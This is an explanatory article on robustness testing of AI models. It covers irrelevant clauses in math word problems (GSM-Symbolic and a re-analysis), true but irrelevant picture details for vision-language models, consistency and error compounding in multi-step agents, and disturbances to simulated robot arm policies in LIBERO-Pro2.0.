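GSM-Symbolic tested language models on arithmetic word problems with added clauses that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0% and Phi-3-mini's by more than 65%.

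Newer models do much better if the added clause is clearly irrelevant, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new one for each of 945 questions. On the full set, the combined accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as in the 2024 results. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 clauses it classified as truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a clause that gave last month's price, because a reader might think that price applied. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which could be due to chance.

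With only 117 questions, the test can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of two or three. The filter may also have made the test easier. It kept clauses that a model had recognized as irrelevant, and other models probably recognize many of the same ones. ImageNet-A's filter, by contrast, kept images that had fooled a model. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drop was still too small to distinguish from chance. Human judges would provide better evidence because they might keep clauses that mislead models but not people.

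The post concludes that models reasonably guessed that the extra facts mattered, but this doesn't fully explain the 2024 results. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems before each question. Every problem included an irrelevant clause, and its solution showed the models that they should ignore it. Llama-3-8B still did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

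### True but irrelevant details in pictures

VLM-RobustBench tests vision-language models on pictures with damage such as blur or noise, which makes the relevant details harder to see. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps those details clear and adds others that are true but irrelevant to the question. Its test set, Distract-Bench, has 506 pictures, including charts, mathematical diagrams and everyday scenes.

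They started with 800 pictures and questions from existing benchmarks and edited 100 by hand. For the rest, GPT-5.5 used these examples to write editing instructions, which an image generator carried out. People then checked every picture and removed those where the addition was false, implausible or relevant to the answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the additions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

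| Model | Original pictures | With distractions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

With distractions, all six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the models they were compared with, and the share of accuracy they kept was 5.0 points smaller on average. Under ordinary damage to the same pictures, the share they kept was 1.3 points larger on average.

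Five of the six comparisons use the same Qwen2.5 model, so together they provide weaker evidence than six separate comparisons would. If that model happened to do well on the edited pictures, all five reasoning models would look worse by comparison. The two Qwen3 models' drops differ by only 2.8 points, or about 14 pictures. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

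Sun and colleagues also checked how often the models mentioned the added detail. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones, which suggests that the details often caused its errors. But wrong answers that mentioned the detail made up 11.3% of all its answers, and adding the details lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points, so it may have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

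### Agents that must succeed every time

A software agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a file, editing it and running a program. The agent's average success rate doesn't show whether a user can rely on it. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks and both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task.

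| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Chance that two runs of a task have the same outcome | 100% | 68% |

Agent A is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result, if they know which 80 tasks it can do, while Agent B is more useful when a program can check the results and retry the failed attempts.

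Consistency can rise or fall when average success rises. If A's developers improve it so that it succeeds half the time on each of the 20 tasks it used to fail, its average rises from 80% to 90%, but the chance that two runs of a task have the same outcome falls from 100% to 90%. If B's average rose to 90%, that chance would rise from 68% to 82%. Testers therefore have to repeat each task and report average success and consistency separately.

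To measure robustness, the tester runs the same tasks with and without a disturbance, such as reworded instructions or a tool that responds slowly, and compares the success rates. Repeating the runs without a disturbance shows how much the success rate varies even when nothing is changed.

### Why an early disturbance can do more harm

An agent's or robot's mistake can change the inputs it receives next, whereas an image classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next image. An agent that opens the wrong file may copy wrong figures into a report and then base a decision on it. A robot that knocks over a cup faces a scene that may not resemble anything in its training data.

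Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success at each of a task's 20 steps, and any failure ruins the task. The agent completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its tasks. Suppose a disturbance then lowers the chance to 90% for every later step. If it comes before the first step, the completion rate falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If it comes before the nineteenth, the rate is 0.99¹⁸ × 0.9², or 68%. The same disturbance is much more harmful early on, at least for an agent that can't recover. An agent that notices the error and corrects it may lose only a little time, so tests of such agents also need to measure recovery.

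### LIBERO-Pro2.0: disturbing a robot before and during a task

Many robot tests deal mainly with perception, including most of the competition described in *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026). *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out instructions such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The system that controls the arm, called a policy, determines each movement from camera images and the instruction.

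The researchers added 22 changes that are in place before the task begins, such as a different camera position, and 20 that occur while the arm is moving, such as an object moving, something blocking the camera's view, or commands arriving late. They tested 17 policies on eight tasks, with 335 valid combinations of task and change. People reviewed every combination in six rounds to check that the task was still possible.

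The table shows the success rates of six of the policies.

| Policy | No change | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32 points with changes before the task and 26.5 points with changes during it. A policy that does well without changes is not necessarily robust. FastWAM, for example, beats π0.5 on ordinary tasks but does worse with both kinds of change.

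Such reversals are exceptions. Policies that succeed more often on unchanged tasks usually also succeed more often when something changes during the task. The correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.94, or 0.79 without the two weakest policies. But success on unchanged tasks correlates only weakly with the number of points lost to the changes (−0.22). Better policies therefore succeed more often under changes mainly because they start from a higher level. These figures come from only eight tasks, so other tasks might give a different ranking.

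Testing a robot with a change made before the task starts can't replace testing it with a similar change made partway through. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the target location for the object was changed before the start, but in only 29.2% when it was changed partway through. When the camera was changed instead, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts if the change came before the start and 60.8% if it came partway through, possibly because the arm had already done part of the task by then.

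Reworded instructions seemed to cause little trouble. When the instructions were reworded from the start, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at least 81% of the time. But when the researchers replaced an instruction with meaningless text, some high-scoring policies barely changed their movements. They also reached for an object's usual position after it had moved. A policy that ignores its instructions passes every paraphrase test, so testers also need instructions that call for a different action.

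### Recovery and combined disturbances

The researchers tested whether policies use what they see after a disturbance by comparing their success with normal camera images and with an image frozen just before the disturbance. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with normal images and 0% with the frozen one. Without a disturbance, its success rate was about 51 percentage points higher with normal images than with a frozen one. The model therefore used new images in ordinary tasks but could rarely use them to find an object that had moved.

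Robot policies often plan several movements at once and carry them out before taking a new observation. Taking observations more often did not reliably help. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, the average success rate was 21.6% when policies carried out the whole plan before observing again, 24.1% when they carried out half of it, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

Pausing after the disturbance had a much larger effect. The last column of the table is calculated from the published changes in success.

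| Policy | No disturbance | Disturbance | Disturbance followed by a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 48.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 61.6% | 89.7% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 94.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 72.2% | 98.2% |

For four of the five policies, pausing the arm almost cancelled the effect of the disturbance. Some disturbances, such as a delay or a blocked view, may pass while the arm waits, but that wouldn't explain an improvement when an object has moved permanently, so the size of the improvement is surprising. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed attempt lowered average success for all five, by 17 to 41 points.

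Some combinations of changes caused far more failures than the single changes would suggest. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts with one change and 92.5% with another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 65% of attempts with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same pair. The pair may have made most of the tasks impossible, since different policies scored so similarly and 12.5% is exactly one task in eight. People reviewed 335 cases, but these contained only single changes, so the review did not check whether tasks were still possible with both.

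The researchers also trained π0.5 further on 80 demonstrations that included five kinds of disturbance. On new tasks with the same kinds of disturbance, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two-thirds of the gain came from tasks with obstacles in the arm's path, where the success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With changed cameras, the success rate reached only 20.8%. These results show how well the training carries over to new tasks but, as with image models trained on blur, not whether it helps the policy handle kinds of disturbance absent from its training.
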